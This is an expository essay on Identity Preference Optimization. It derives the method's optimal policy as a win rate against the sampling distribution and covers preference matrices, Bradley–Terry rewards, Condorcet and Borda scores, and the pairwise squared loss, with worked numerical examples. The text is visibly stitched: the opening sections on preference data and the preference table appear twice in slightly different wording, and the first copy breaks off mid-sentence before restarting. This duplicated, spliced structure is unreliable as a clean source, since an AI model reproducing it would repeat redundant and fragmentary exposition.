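# IPO's optimal policy as a win rate against the sampling distribution

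## Preference data and the distributions it is drawn from

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. To make a chatbot, developers first train a model to predict text from a very large corpus, usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), and then use comparisons between answers to train the model to favour the ones people prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do this last step without reinforcement learning. Its method, DPO, assumes that every response has a hidden quality score. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced IPO, which keeps much of DPO's method but drops that assumption.

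Here, a language model is a policy, written π, that gives a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. With unlimited data, IPO's optimal policy depends on how often each response would beat another response picked at random. It therefore depends on the distribution those other responses come from, which in turn depends on how the dataset was built.

### From a prompt to a table of probabilities

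Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to blame a busy week and let the professor deal with it. A judge picks the polite one, and the dataset records the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not how close the choice was.

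The theory assumes that preference records are produced in a particular way, which *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) describes in full. A prompt is drawn from a distribution of prompts, and a single policy independently generates two responses to it. The judge then prefers one response over the other with a probability that depends on the prompt and both responses. Azar and colleagues use the same set-up and write μ for the sampling distribution, from which both responses are drawn. Because they share this distribution, neither response is designated as the better one before the judge compares them.

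For a fixed prompt, the preference matrix P has a row and a column for each possible response. Its entry P(i,j) is the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers response i to response j. For every pair, P(i,j) + P(j,i) = 1, so P(i,i) = 1/2. A real model has far too many possible responses for anyone to write this matrix down, but we can use it to work out what training would do with unlimited preference data.

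The entries are probabilities because people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), for instance, looked at HelpSteer2, a set of about 12,000 response pairs with three to five annotators on each. Annotators split over which response was better on 24% of the pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

People also disagree with themselves. In an experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The figure was 73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones. The direction of these results is unsurprising, but I would not rely on the exact numbers, because ten people is a very small sample and one response in each pair drew on the participant's own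 personal details, which may make the choice unusual.

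## Preference data and the distributions it is drawn from

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Chatbot developers first train a model to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually then train it further on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). IPO belongs to a later step, in which comparisons between answers are used to train the model towards the ones people prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to do this step without reinforcement learning. Its method, DPO, assumes that every response has a hidden quality score. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) introduced IPO, which keeps much of DPO's method but drops this assumption.

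Here, a language model is a policy π that gives a probability distribution over possible responses for each prompt. With unlimited data, IPO's optimal policy depends on how often each response would be preferred to another response picked at random. It therefore depends on which responses can be picked, and that depends on how the dataset was built.

### From a prompt to a table of probabilities

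Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response is a polite apology with a new deadline. The other is advice to blame a busy week and let the professor deal with it. A judge picks the polite one, and the prompt, the winner and the loser become one record in the dataset.

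The theory assumes that each preference record is produced in three steps, which *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) sets out in full. First, a prompt is drawn from a distribution of prompts. A single policy then generates two responses to it independently. Finally, the judge prefers one response to the other with a probability that depends on the prompt and both responses. Azar and colleagues use the same set-up and write μ for the distribution that both responses come from, here called the sampling distribution. Because both responses are drawn from μ, neither is designated as the better one before the judge compares them.

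For a fixed prompt, the preference matrix P has a row and a column for each possible response, and its entry P(i,j) is the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers response i to response j. For any pair, P(i,j) + P(j,i) = 1, so P(i,i) = 1/2. A real model has too many possible responses for anyone to write this matrix down, but the matrix is useful for working out what training would do with unlimited data.

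The entries are probabilities because people disagree. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 response pairs, each judged by three to five annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators split over which response was better in 24% of these pairs, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, while choosing at random would give about 50%. The figure was 73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones. The sample was very small, and one response in each pair drew on the participant's personal details, so the exact numbers may not apply to ordinary annotation.

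An entry of 0.75 can therefore mean that three quarters of people firmly prefer i, or that everybody prefers i three times out of four. The matrix does not distinguish these cases. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. They worry about answers with no preference behind them, and about answers that follow the order of presentation or the surface wording. These answers also enter P, and no method that takes P as its input can filter them out.

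Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent deployments reduce several annotators' labels to a majority vote, which turns an entry of 0.6 into a 1. Everything below assumes that these fractions are kept.

### The opponents and the anchor

IPO uses two distributions. A response's score is the probability that it is preferred to a response drawn from the sampling distribution μ. Training penalises the model for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model before preference training.

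The sampling distribution μ and the reference policy π_ref are easy to conflate, and the literature does conflate them. Azar and colleagues introduce μ as the "behavior policy" and in the next sentence say that "the reference policy" generates the two responses, although their objective treats μ and π_ref as separate objects. The standard recipe for DPO makes them equal by construction, since Rafailov and colleagues sample both responses from π_ref before collecting labels and training.

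"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" notes that people would rather reuse a public preference dataset than collect a new one. If the model that wrote the responses is available, it serves as π_ref, so π_ref is the same as μ, the distribution the responses were sampled from. If it isn't, π_ref is instead a model trained to imitate the preferred responses in the dataset. This reduces the difference between π_ref and μ but doesn't eliminate it.

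The gap can be wide, as it is with the widely used UltraFeedback dataset. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (*UltraFeedback*, 2023) took about 64,000 instructions, had four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score the answers. The pool ranged from small open models to GPT-4 itself. When someone trains a new model on this data, μ is a mixture of other people's models, several of them now very old. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes IPO runs on similar data, built from a pool of 30 models.

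Convenience explains most of this. According to *DCRM* (2025), a dataset of other models' responses does not depend on π_ref, so it can be reused for any new model without more sampling or labelling. The alternative is on-policy data, meaning pairs of responses from the model being trained or a recent checkpoint. Fully online versions need a judge throughout training, which *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns can significantly raise computing and annotation costs. A cheaper option is an automatic judge. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the current policy answers each UltraFeedback prompt twice and a ranker, PairRM, picks the preferred response.

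Preference data often does not fit the idealised model, even with a generous choice of μ. The common two-response version of UltraFeedback pairs the top-scoring answer with one of the other three at random, so the pair is not two independent draws. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) uses no judge. It pairs a response from a 3-billion-parameter model with one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and labels the larger model's response the winner. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (September 2026) describes DPO training on an existing dataset that follows the same recipe, with models of 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Pairs like these have no single μ, so results about IPO's optimum apply to them only by analogy.

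A mismatch between μ and π_ref can also leave IPO without a unique optimum. Azar and colleagues consider three responses that are equally likely under π_ref, where μ only ever produces two of them. Comparisons determine the ratio of the policy's probabilities for those two but not the probability of the third, so infinitely many policies fit the data equally well. Their proof that IPO has a unique optimum therefore assumes that μ and π_ref can produce the same set of responses.

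### The penalty for leaving the reference

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved from its reference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take each response, compute the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes it than the reference did, and average over the responses that the new policy gives:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_i π(i) log( π(i) / π_ref(i) )

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses and the other policy splits it 90–10, the divergence is about 0.37, using natural logarithms. The divergence is infinite if that policy puts any probability on a response that has zero probability under the reference.

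Training then maximises the policy's average score minus τ times this divergence, where τ is the regularisation strength. Rafailov and colleagues write that ordinary reward-based training includes the penalty to keep the model near responses whose scores are reliable and to stop it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

To see the effect of τ, suppose there are two responses, A and B, every judge prefers A, and both μ and π_ref give each a probability of 1/2. Azar and colleagues calculate that IPO's optimal policy gives A the probability σ(1/(2τ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. At τ = 10 this is 51%, barely above the reference's 50%. At τ = 1 it is 62%, and at τ = 0.1 it is over 99%. When τ is small, even a slight difference in score can move a lot of probability, so errors in the scores matter more.

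In their original papers, Rafailov and colleagues write β for τ, while Halpern and colleagues write β for 1/τ.

### The assumption that IPO drops

The hidden quality score comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response i a reward r(i) and sets

P(i,j) = σ( r(i) − r(j) )

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response whose reward is higher by one wins 73% of the time. The formula can be derived by assuming that a judge perceives each reward with some random error and picks the response whose reward looks larger. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape, the result is exactly the logistic curve.

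Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits such a reward to the comparisons, then trains the policy to maximise that reward minus the KL penalty. DPO expresses the reward in terms of the policy, so fitting the comparisons trains the policy in a single step. Both methods rely on the assumption that one number per response is enough to describe how judges choose.

### Cycles, Condorcet winners and Borda scores

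One number per response forces preferences into a line. Preferences are transitive when i over j and j over k imply i over k, and they are cyclic, or intransitive, when they form a loop instead. For a group, "i over j" means that i wins more than half the time. A group can go in circles even if each of its members is perfectly consistent, as a small example from Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, shows. Three annotators rank three responses, here the colours red, blue and green:

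| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Red | Green | Blue |
| Middle | Blue | Red | Green |
| Worst | Green | Blue | Red |

Ana and Bob prefer red to blue, Ana and Carla prefer blue to green, and Bob and Carla prefer green to red. Each preference has a majority of two out of three, and the majorities form a cycle. No Bradley–Terry rewards can produce this cycle, because a 2/3 majority needs a reward gap of about 0.69, and three such gaps would put red's reward about 2.08 above itself.

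Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) stress in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that pooled preferences can be cyclic even if no single person's are. Whether a single person's preferences can be cyclic is an old dispute. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), if all rankings were equally likely, a cycle somewhere would become nearly certain as the number of responses grew, though real rankings are not random.

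A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response more than half the time. The three colours form a cycle and have no Condorcet winner, but some sets of responses have both. Azar and colleagues test IPO on a matrix of four responses in which the first three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them 75% of the time, so the fourth is a Condorcet winner.

The Borda score takes an average instead of asking for a clean sweep. In voting theory it is a candidate's average success against the alternatives. Halpern and colleagues define it for language models with the sampling distribution as the source of alternatives, and count ties as half a win:

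s(i) = Σ_j μ(j) P(i,j)

This is the win rate, and it is the score that IPO uses.

The Borda score and the Condorcet criterion can disagree even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. In another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two voters rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats each rival by three votes to two. But red has a higher Borda score than blue because all five voters put red above green. With μ spread evenly over the three colours, red's win rate is about 0.63 and blue's is about 0.57.

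Removing green from the sample reverses the order. With μ split evenly between red and blue, blue scores 0.55 and red 0.45. The five voters' preferences and the entries of P are the same as before, and only the weights on those entries have changed. One question, then, is how far IPO's optimal policy depends on which responses were sampled. Another is whether a ranking by win rate still shows which response people want when preferences form a cycle, as they do for Ana, Bob and Carla. With μ even over their three colours, every win rate is exactly one half, although each colour loses to another by two votes to one.

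## How IPO's optimal policy comes to depend on a win rate

Azar and colleagues posted their paper in October 2023, and it appeared at AISTATS in 2024. Supporters and critics of a fixed sampling distribution both accept its main result. With unlimited data, IPO's optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times an exponential function of its win rate.

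The derivation first finds the policy that maximises an objective. It then shows that a simple loss on labelled pairs leads to the same policy, so training doesn't require estimating a win rate.

### The ΨPO objective

Azar and colleagues begin with a family of objectives that they call ΨPO (Ψ-preference optimisation). For a given prompt, the best policy is the one that maximises

E[ Ψ(P(i,j)) ] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref), where i comes from π and j comes from μ

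The policy generates a response i, the sampling distribution generates a competing response j, and the function Ψ converts the probability that i is preferred to j into a score. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. The second term is the usual penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

If Ψ is the log-odds of winning, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, ΨPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. Log-odds are the inverse of the logistic function, so the payoff for i against j is r(i) − r(j). Averaging over the opponents gives r(i) minus the average reward under μ. That average is the same for every i, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Without it, the objective is the RLHF objective of average reward minus the KL penalty, and the optimal policy doesn't depend on μ. Rafailov and colleagues had already shown that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF.

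### Why IPO uses the identity

Log-odds cause trouble because they have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to about 99.6%. A policy can therefore gain as much from a tiny improvement on a near-certain win as from a large improvement on an even contest.

If every judge prefers i to j, the log-odds are infinite, so the penalty has no effect and the optimal policy gives j a probability of zero for every value of τ.

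Small samples of preferences are often unanimous even when the underlying preferences are not. Suppose that judges prefer i to j 80% of the time and the dataset compares the two responses three times. The chance that i wins all three is 51%. The observed preference is then 100%, and the best policy for that data never produces j. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that some public datasets have just two responses and one label for each prompt, which makes every observed preference 0 or 1. On such data, the policy that minimises DPO's loss does not depend on π_ref. In practice, models trained with DPO do stay near their reference, which Hu, He and Wipf attribute to early stopping and other limits on training.

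This problem affects standard RLHF less. According to Azar and colleagues, its reward model never reaches the infinite rewards that would fit the data perfectly, and this underfitting keeps the final policy close to the reference. DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model.

The remedy is a Ψ with an upper limit. Azar and colleagues choose the identity, Ψ(q) = q, which gives IPO its name. The payoff for i against j is now P(i,j) itself, and averaging it over opponents from μ gives the win rate s(i). The objective becomes

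Σ_i π(i) s(i) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the RLHF objective with the win rate as the reward. It does not use Bradley–Terry, because win rates are defined for every preference matrix, including one with cycles. Hu and colleagues and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also present IPO this way, although both draw the opponents from π_ref.

### The optimal policy

The policy that maximises this objective is

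π*(i) = π_ref(i) exp(s(i)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ_j π_ref(j) exp(s(j)/τ)

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Papers often leave it out and write π*(i) ∝ π_ref(i) exp(s(i)/τ).

The proof is short. Divide the objective by τ, which does not move its maximum, and write out the KL divergence:

Σ_i π(i) [ s(i)/τ − log( π(i)/π_ref(i) ) ]

Since s(i)/τ is the logarithm of exp(s(i)/τ), the two terms in the bracket combine into one logarithm:

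Σ_i π(i) log( π_ref(i) exp(s(i)/τ) / π(i) )

The numerator inside the logarithm is Z π*(i), by the definition of π*. Substitute this, and use the fact that the probabilities π(i) sum to one:

log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, so maximizing this expression means minimizing the KL divergence. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so π = π* is the unique maximizer.

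This argument relies on s(i) being a fixed number, which it is as long as μ stays fixed. If the opponents were sampled from π instead, the scores would change with the policy, and π would appear on both sides of the formula.

The bounded payoff limits how much IPO can change the odds between two responses. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the odds can change by a factor of at most exp(1/τ), however certain the judges are. That limit is about 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

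As τ grows, π* approaches π_ref. As τ shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest win rate, assuming there is no tie. Hu and colleagues prove that IPO, unlike DPO, behaves this way even when every preference is 0 or 1. But they regard the small-τ limit as a defect, because they want a small τ to give a policy that reflects the proportions in which people prefer different answers. In one test, they built Bradley–Terry preferences from a policy that gave three responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With τ = 0.00001, both IPO and DPO converged to the first response alone.

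### A loss that needs only labels

The formula for π* is hard to use directly for training. Z is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. Estimating s(i) would mean comparing each response with many opponents, and reinforcement learning on the estimates would require still more computation. Azar and colleagues avoid all of these steps.

Z disappears when the formula is applied to two responses and one result is divided by the other. For any policy π, define

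h_π(i,j) = log( π(i) π_ref(j) / ( π(j) π_ref(i) ) )

This measures how far training has moved the odds between i and j away from the reference odds. For the optimal policy, the formula gives

h_π*(i,j) = ( s(i) − s(j) ) / τ

There is one such equation for each pair of responses, and solving all of them recovers π*. To turn the equations into a loss, take the squared error in each and average over pairs in which i and j both come from μ:

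E[ ( h_π(i,j) − (s(i) − s(j))/τ )² ]

The optimal policy makes this loss zero, and it is the only minimum provided that μ and π_ref can produce the same set of responses. If we write the policy in terms of logits, the unnormalised log-probabilities that a model computes, the loss is a quadratic function of the differences between them. The only way to change the logits without changing any of these differences is to add the same constant to all of them, which doesn't change the policy.

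The loss still contains the unknown win rates. The last step replaces their difference with a single label, I(i,j), which is 1 if the judge preferred i and 0 if the judge preferred j:

E[ ( h_π(i,j) − I(i,j)/τ )² ]

Proposition 3 in the paper states that the two losses differ only by a term that does not depend on π, so the same policy minimizes both. The average label for a pair is P(i,j), which usually differs from s(i) − s(j), so the losses have different targets for individual pairs and agree, up to that term, only after averaging over all pairs.

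For the proof, write v(i) = log(π(i)/π_ref(i)), so that h_π(i,j) = v(i) − v(j). Expanding each square gives three terms. The first, h_π(i,j)², is the same in both losses. The squared target does not involve π. Only the cross-terms remain, so it is enough to show that

E[ h_π(i,j) I(i,j) ] = E[ h_π(i,j) (s(i) − s(j)) ]

Start with the left side, and split it into the average of v(i) I(i,j) minus the average of v(j) I(i,j). In the first part, hold i fixed. Because j is an independent draw from μ, the average label is the win rate s(i). In the second part, hold j fixed. Because i is an independent draw from the same μ, it beats j with probability 1 − s(j). This gives

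E[ v(i) s(i) ] − E[ v(j) (1 − s(j)) ] = E[ v(i) (2s(i) − 1) ]

The two averages merge into one because i and j have the same distribution.

Multiplying out the right side gives the terms v(i)s(i) and v(j)s(j), which have the same average and together contribute 2E[ v(i)s(i) ], and the mixed terms v(i)s(j) and v(j)s(i). Because i and j are independent, each mixed term has average E[v] E[s]. The average win rate E[s] is 1/2, because two independent draws from the same distribution are equally likely to win. The right side is therefore 2E[ v(i)s(i) ] − E[ v(i) ], which equals the left side.

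The derivation assumes that the two items in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution μ. Independence makes the average label for a fixed i equal to s(i) and lets the mixed terms separate. Because both items come from μ, the average label for a fixed j is 1 − s(j), the two averages can be merged, and the average win rate is 1/2. If either assumption fails, minimising the label loss generally gives a different policy.

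Each record in a dataset has a winner w and a loser l, and it can enter the loss in either order. As the pair (w,l) it has label 1, and as (l,w) it has label 0. Since h_π(l,w) = −h_π(w,l), averaging the two orders gives

½ ( h_π(w,l) − 1/τ )² + ½ h_π(w,l)² = ( h_π(w,l) − 1/(2τ) )² + a constant

The squared term on the right is the IPO loss. Computing it takes only four probabilities, those of the winner and the loser under the model and under the reference.

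### Where the averaging happens

The target in the IPO loss is always 1/(2τ), however strong the preference is. The strength of a preference affects training through the records in which the usual favourite loses. If i beats j 75% of the time, three quarters of their records have a target of 1/(2τ) for h_π(i,j), and the quarter that j wins have a target of −1/(2τ). The average target is 0.25/τ, or in general (P(i,j) − 1/2)/τ.

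A policy usually cannot match all these targets at once, because there is one target for every pair of responses but only one number v(i) for each response. Training on the squared loss finds the best compromise, which is where the win rate comes from.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove the result by this route. They start from the loss on pairs and set its derivative to zero. In the derivative for response i, the difference v(i) − v(j) appears once with weight P(i,j), from the records that i won, and once with weight P(j,i), from those that j won. These weights sum to one, so the preference probabilities cancel from that part of the equation. What is left is

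v(i) − v̄ = ( s(i) − 1/2 ) / τ

where v̄ is the average of v under μ. A response's probability therefore rises or falls, relative to the reference, according to how far its win rate is above or below one half. Since v̄ is the same for every response, rescaling the probabilities absorbs it, and the result is the formula for π* again. This proof also relies on independent draws from a single μ, because each pair enters the loss with weight μ(i)μ(j).

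Hu and colleagues note that the two losses match because the reward is the win rate, and that other rewards generally break the match. The average of many 0-or-1 labels for a pair approaches P(i,j), which is enough for the identity to hold. Log-odds would not work as the reward because the log-odds of each label is plus or minus infinity, so averaging them cannot recover the log-odds of P(i,j).

When both draws produce the same response, h_π is zero under every policy, so the pair adds only a constant to the loss, and a dataset can omit it without affecting training. A response's tie with itself still counts as half a win in s(i).

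### Two responses

The formula explains the earlier example of two responses, with unanimous judges and a uniform μ and π_ref. Call the preferred response y1 and the other y2. Half of y1's opponents are y2, which it always beats, and the other half are y1 itself, which counts as a tie. Its win rate is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and by the same reasoning y2's is 1/4. The formula then gives

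π*(y1) = exp(0.75/τ) / ( exp(0.75/τ) + exp(0.25/τ) ) = σ(1/(2τ))

This is where the earlier percentages for different values of τ come from.

The same example confirms that labels lead to the right policy. When two independent draws differ, they are equally likely to be (y1,y2) or (y2,y1). The first order contributes (h − 1/τ)² to the loss and the second contributes h², where h = h_π(y1,y2). Their sum is smallest at h = 1/(2τ), which is the difference in win rates, 3/4 − 1/4, divided by τ.

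With only two responses, μ does not affect the optimal policy. If μ gives y1 a probability of 0.9, the win rates fall to 0.55 and 0.05, but the difference is still 1/2. In general, the difference is P(y1,y2) − 1/2 for every μ. The sampling distribution can change the optimal policy only when there is a third response, because y1 and y2 may then have different win rates against it.

### What the win rate ranks

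The win rate s determines how much each response's probability rises or falls relative to the reference. A response with a higher win rate has a higher ratio π*(i)/π_ref(i), but it can still be less probable under π* if it was less probable under π_ref.

The two responses, the unanimous judges and the uniform μ stay the same in this example, but π_ref gives y1 a probability of 0.1 and y2 a probability of 0.9. At τ = 1, the odds of y1 to y2 under the optimal policy are (0.1/0.9) × exp(0.5), or about 0.18. Even when training works correctly, it raises y1 only from 10% to about 15%, and the response that every judge rejects keeps the other 85%.

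For any two responses, π* makes i more probable than j exactly when

s(i) − s(j) > τ log( π_ref(j)/π_ref(i) )

In the example, this requires τ below about 0.23. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves a matching result for individual records. If log(π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)) is less than −1/(2τ), a model can have zero IPO loss on a record and still give the winner a lower probability than the loser.

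Whole responses from a language model often differ in probability by much more than 9 to 1. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose each extra token halves the probability on average. A response 50 tokens longer is then about 10^15 times less probable. At τ = 0.1, IPO can change the odds by a factor of at most about 22,000, so the longer response remains far less probable.

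This is less worrying than it sounds because users care more about how often a model gives a good answer than about which text is most probable. If all the good answers have the same win rate, their total probability changes by the same factor as each answer's probability, whatever their lengths.

The distinction affects how to read theoretical results. Chen and colleagues assume a uniform π_ref when they study how IPO ranks responses, which makes ranking by π* equivalent to ranking by π*/π_ref. They extend their results to other reference policies by using log(π*(i)/π_ref(i)) to rank responses. With a non-uniform reference, a theorem that IPO ranks the best response first means that this response has the largest ratio of π* to π_ref, but another response may still be more probable under π*.

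When π_ref equals μ, IPO's optimal policy wins at least half the time against μ, because the reference itself would win exactly half the time and incurs no penalty. When π_ref and μ differ, the optimal policy can lose to μ on average. In the example with a 10% reference probability for y1, it beats a draw from μ only about 33% of the time, compared with 30% for the reference. This qualifies a common description of the optimum, given in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024), as a policy that is preferred over μ and regularised towards π_ref.

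### Four responses

Azar and colleagues also test IPO on the earlier four-response matrix, in which three responses form a cycle and the fourth beats all three. Each row below gives the probabilities that one response beats each of the others. The last three columns give that response's win rate under a uniform μ and its probability under the optimal policy when π_ref is also uniform.

| | vs y1 | vs y2 | vs y3 | vs y4 | Win rate | π*, τ = 1 | π*, τ = 0.1 |
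|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4975 | 25% | 12% |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3775 | 22% | 4% |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 23% | 6% |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.6875 | 30% | 78% |

With a uniform μ, each win rate is the average of a row. The Condorcet winner, y4, has the highest win rate and the highest probability. Judges prefer y3 to y1 75% of the time, but y1 has the higher win rate because it beats y2 almost every time. IPO therefore gives y1 a higher probability than y3. These scores hold only for a uniform μ.

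Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO picks y4 while DPO picks y1, and they attribute DPO's choice to the entry of 0.99. I don't think this explanation works for unlimited data and a uniform μ. Under the log-odds objective, the average payoff is about 0.82 for y4 and 0.60 for y1, so y4 still ranks first.

DPO's own loss gives the same winner. The preferences in this matrix do not follow Bradley–Terry, so DPO can only find the rewards that fit them best. Setting the derivative of its loss to zero shows that, at the best fit, the rewards reproduce every response's win rate:

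s(i) = Σ_j μ(j) σ( r(i) − r(j) )

The right side increases with r(i), so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher reward. With a uniform reference, DPO therefore ranks these four responses in the same order as IPO. DPO's reported preference for y1 more likely comes from how the experiment sampled pairs or ran training.

The matrix still illustrates the problem with log-odds. If y1 beat y2 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, its average log-odds would rise to about 1.18, overtaking y4's. Its win rate would rise only from 0.4975 to 0.49975.

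## The case for comparing against a fixed sampling distribution

The derivation doesn't show whether a win rate against μ is worth maximising, but one point in its favour is that it has a direct meaning. A win rate of 0.7 means that a random person prefers the response to a random draw from μ 70% of the time, whether or not people judge responses by anything like a reward. A Bradley–Terry reward can be interpreted only relative to the rewards of other responses, and only if the model fits.

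Azar and colleagues chose this score because it is bounded and does not need the Bradley–Terry model. They also point out that standard RLHF assumes a reward model trained on sampled responses stays accurate on the different responses the policy later produces. IPO has no reward model, but a network trained with it must still generalise to responses outside its training data.

The upper limit on the score matters most when data is scarce. In a small experiment, Azar and colleagues used three responses with one label per pair: *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c*, and *a* beat *c*. DPO converged to always choosing *a* at every value of τ they tried. The win rates of *a*, *b* and *c* are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, so with a uniform reference, IPO's optimal policy puts about 45% probability on *a* at τ = 1 and 96% at τ = 0.1.

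A fixed opponent has practical advantages too. Each policy gets a single score, so policies can't form a cycle in which each one scores higher than the next, and the objective doesn't change during training. The data also suits this opponent best, because the share of comparisons a response wins is an unbiased estimate of its win rate against μ. To estimate a win rate against any other opponent, we would have to reweight the comparisons or predict the results of comparisons that nobody made.

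### Which evaluations respect the data

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a more general argument. They ask which ways of scoring a model respect both people's preferences and how often each response occurs. Their evaluation function φ takes a model, a distribution of prompts, the preference probabilities and an opponent (which they call the anchor), and returns one number. They impose two conditions:

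- **Preference-consistency.** If there is only one prompt, the model always gives response i and the opponent always gives response j, then φ equals Ψ(P(i,j)) for some strictly increasing function Ψ.
- **Prevalence-consistency.** If the model follows policy π₁ with probability a and policy π₂ otherwise, its score is a times the score of π₁ plus (1 − a) times the score of π₂. The same rule holds for mixtures of prompt distributions and for mixtures of opponents.

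They prove that φ satisfies both conditions if and only if it has the form

φ = E[ Ψ(P(i,j)) ]

where the average is over prompts, responses i from the model and responses j from the opponent. If Ψ is the identity, this is the ordinary win rate.

The proof relies on the fact that any policy over a finite set of responses is a mixture of policies that each give one response every time. Suppose that a model writes a polite email 70% of the time and a blunt one 30% of the time, and that the opponent writes each half the time. Prevalence-consistency splits the score into four fixed match-ups, with weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. Preference-consistency gives the value of each match-up. If people prefer the polite email 80% of the time and Ψ is the identity, the score is

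0.35 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.56

The same steps work for any number of responses and prompts. In the other direction, an average of Ψ(P(i,j)) satisfies both conditions automatically.

This result excludes some common measures, such as ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in a dataset for which the model gives the winner a higher probability than the loser. Ranking accuracy is not prevalence-consistent because the model may rarely produce the responses in those pairs.

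Zhang and Ranganath conclude that win rate is the only evaluation that can matter on the basis of preference data alone. This is too strong, because it depends on prevalence-consistency, a substantive assumption that rules out scores that reward variety or penalise a rare but terrible answer by more than its share of the output. Someone who wants either kind of score has a reason to reject the condition, even if they take the preference data seriously.

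The theorem also does not determine Ψ or the opponent. Its conditions hold whether Ψ is the log-odds or the identity, and they hold for any opponent. If Bradley–Terry holds and there is no penalty, the choice makes no difference, since Zhang and Ranganath show that every such objective favours the responses with the highest reward. Otherwise, IPO's use of the identity and the sampling distribution must be justified on other grounds.

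Azar and colleagues' case for a bounded score rules out log-odds but not other functions, such as Ψ(q) = q². The support for the identity comes from the labels, each of which is either 0 or 1. Whatever values we assign to those two outcomes, their average is a straight-line function of P(i,j). So with one label per pair and no model of the preferences, we can get an unbiased estimate of Ψ(P(i,j)) only if Ψ is a straight line, which means the identity up to scale and a constant.

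Experiments give no strong reason to prefer another Ψ. Zhang and Ranganath trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on two datasets, using the identity, the logarithm and the log-odds as Ψ. They also varied the penalty and how they estimated preferences. No Ψ did best across these settings, and how well training minimised its loss was a better predictor of the final win rate than the choice of Ψ.

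The theorem supports IPO's objective more directly than it supports IPO's loss. Zhang and Ranganath do not class losses like IPO's as win-rate optimisation, because lowering the loss before training reaches the optimum does not necessarily raise the win rate.

### The win rate as a percentile

The score has an especially simple reading if everyone shares one strict ranking of the responses. Response i then always beats the responses below it, always loses to those above it and ties with itself, so

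s(i) = μ(responses ranked below i) + μ(i)/2

A response's win rate is its percentile in the sampling distribution, so a response with a win rate of 0.9 is better than about 90% of what that distribution produces. In the earlier example with two responses and unanimous judges, the scores of 3/4 and 1/4 are the midpoints of the top and bottom halves.

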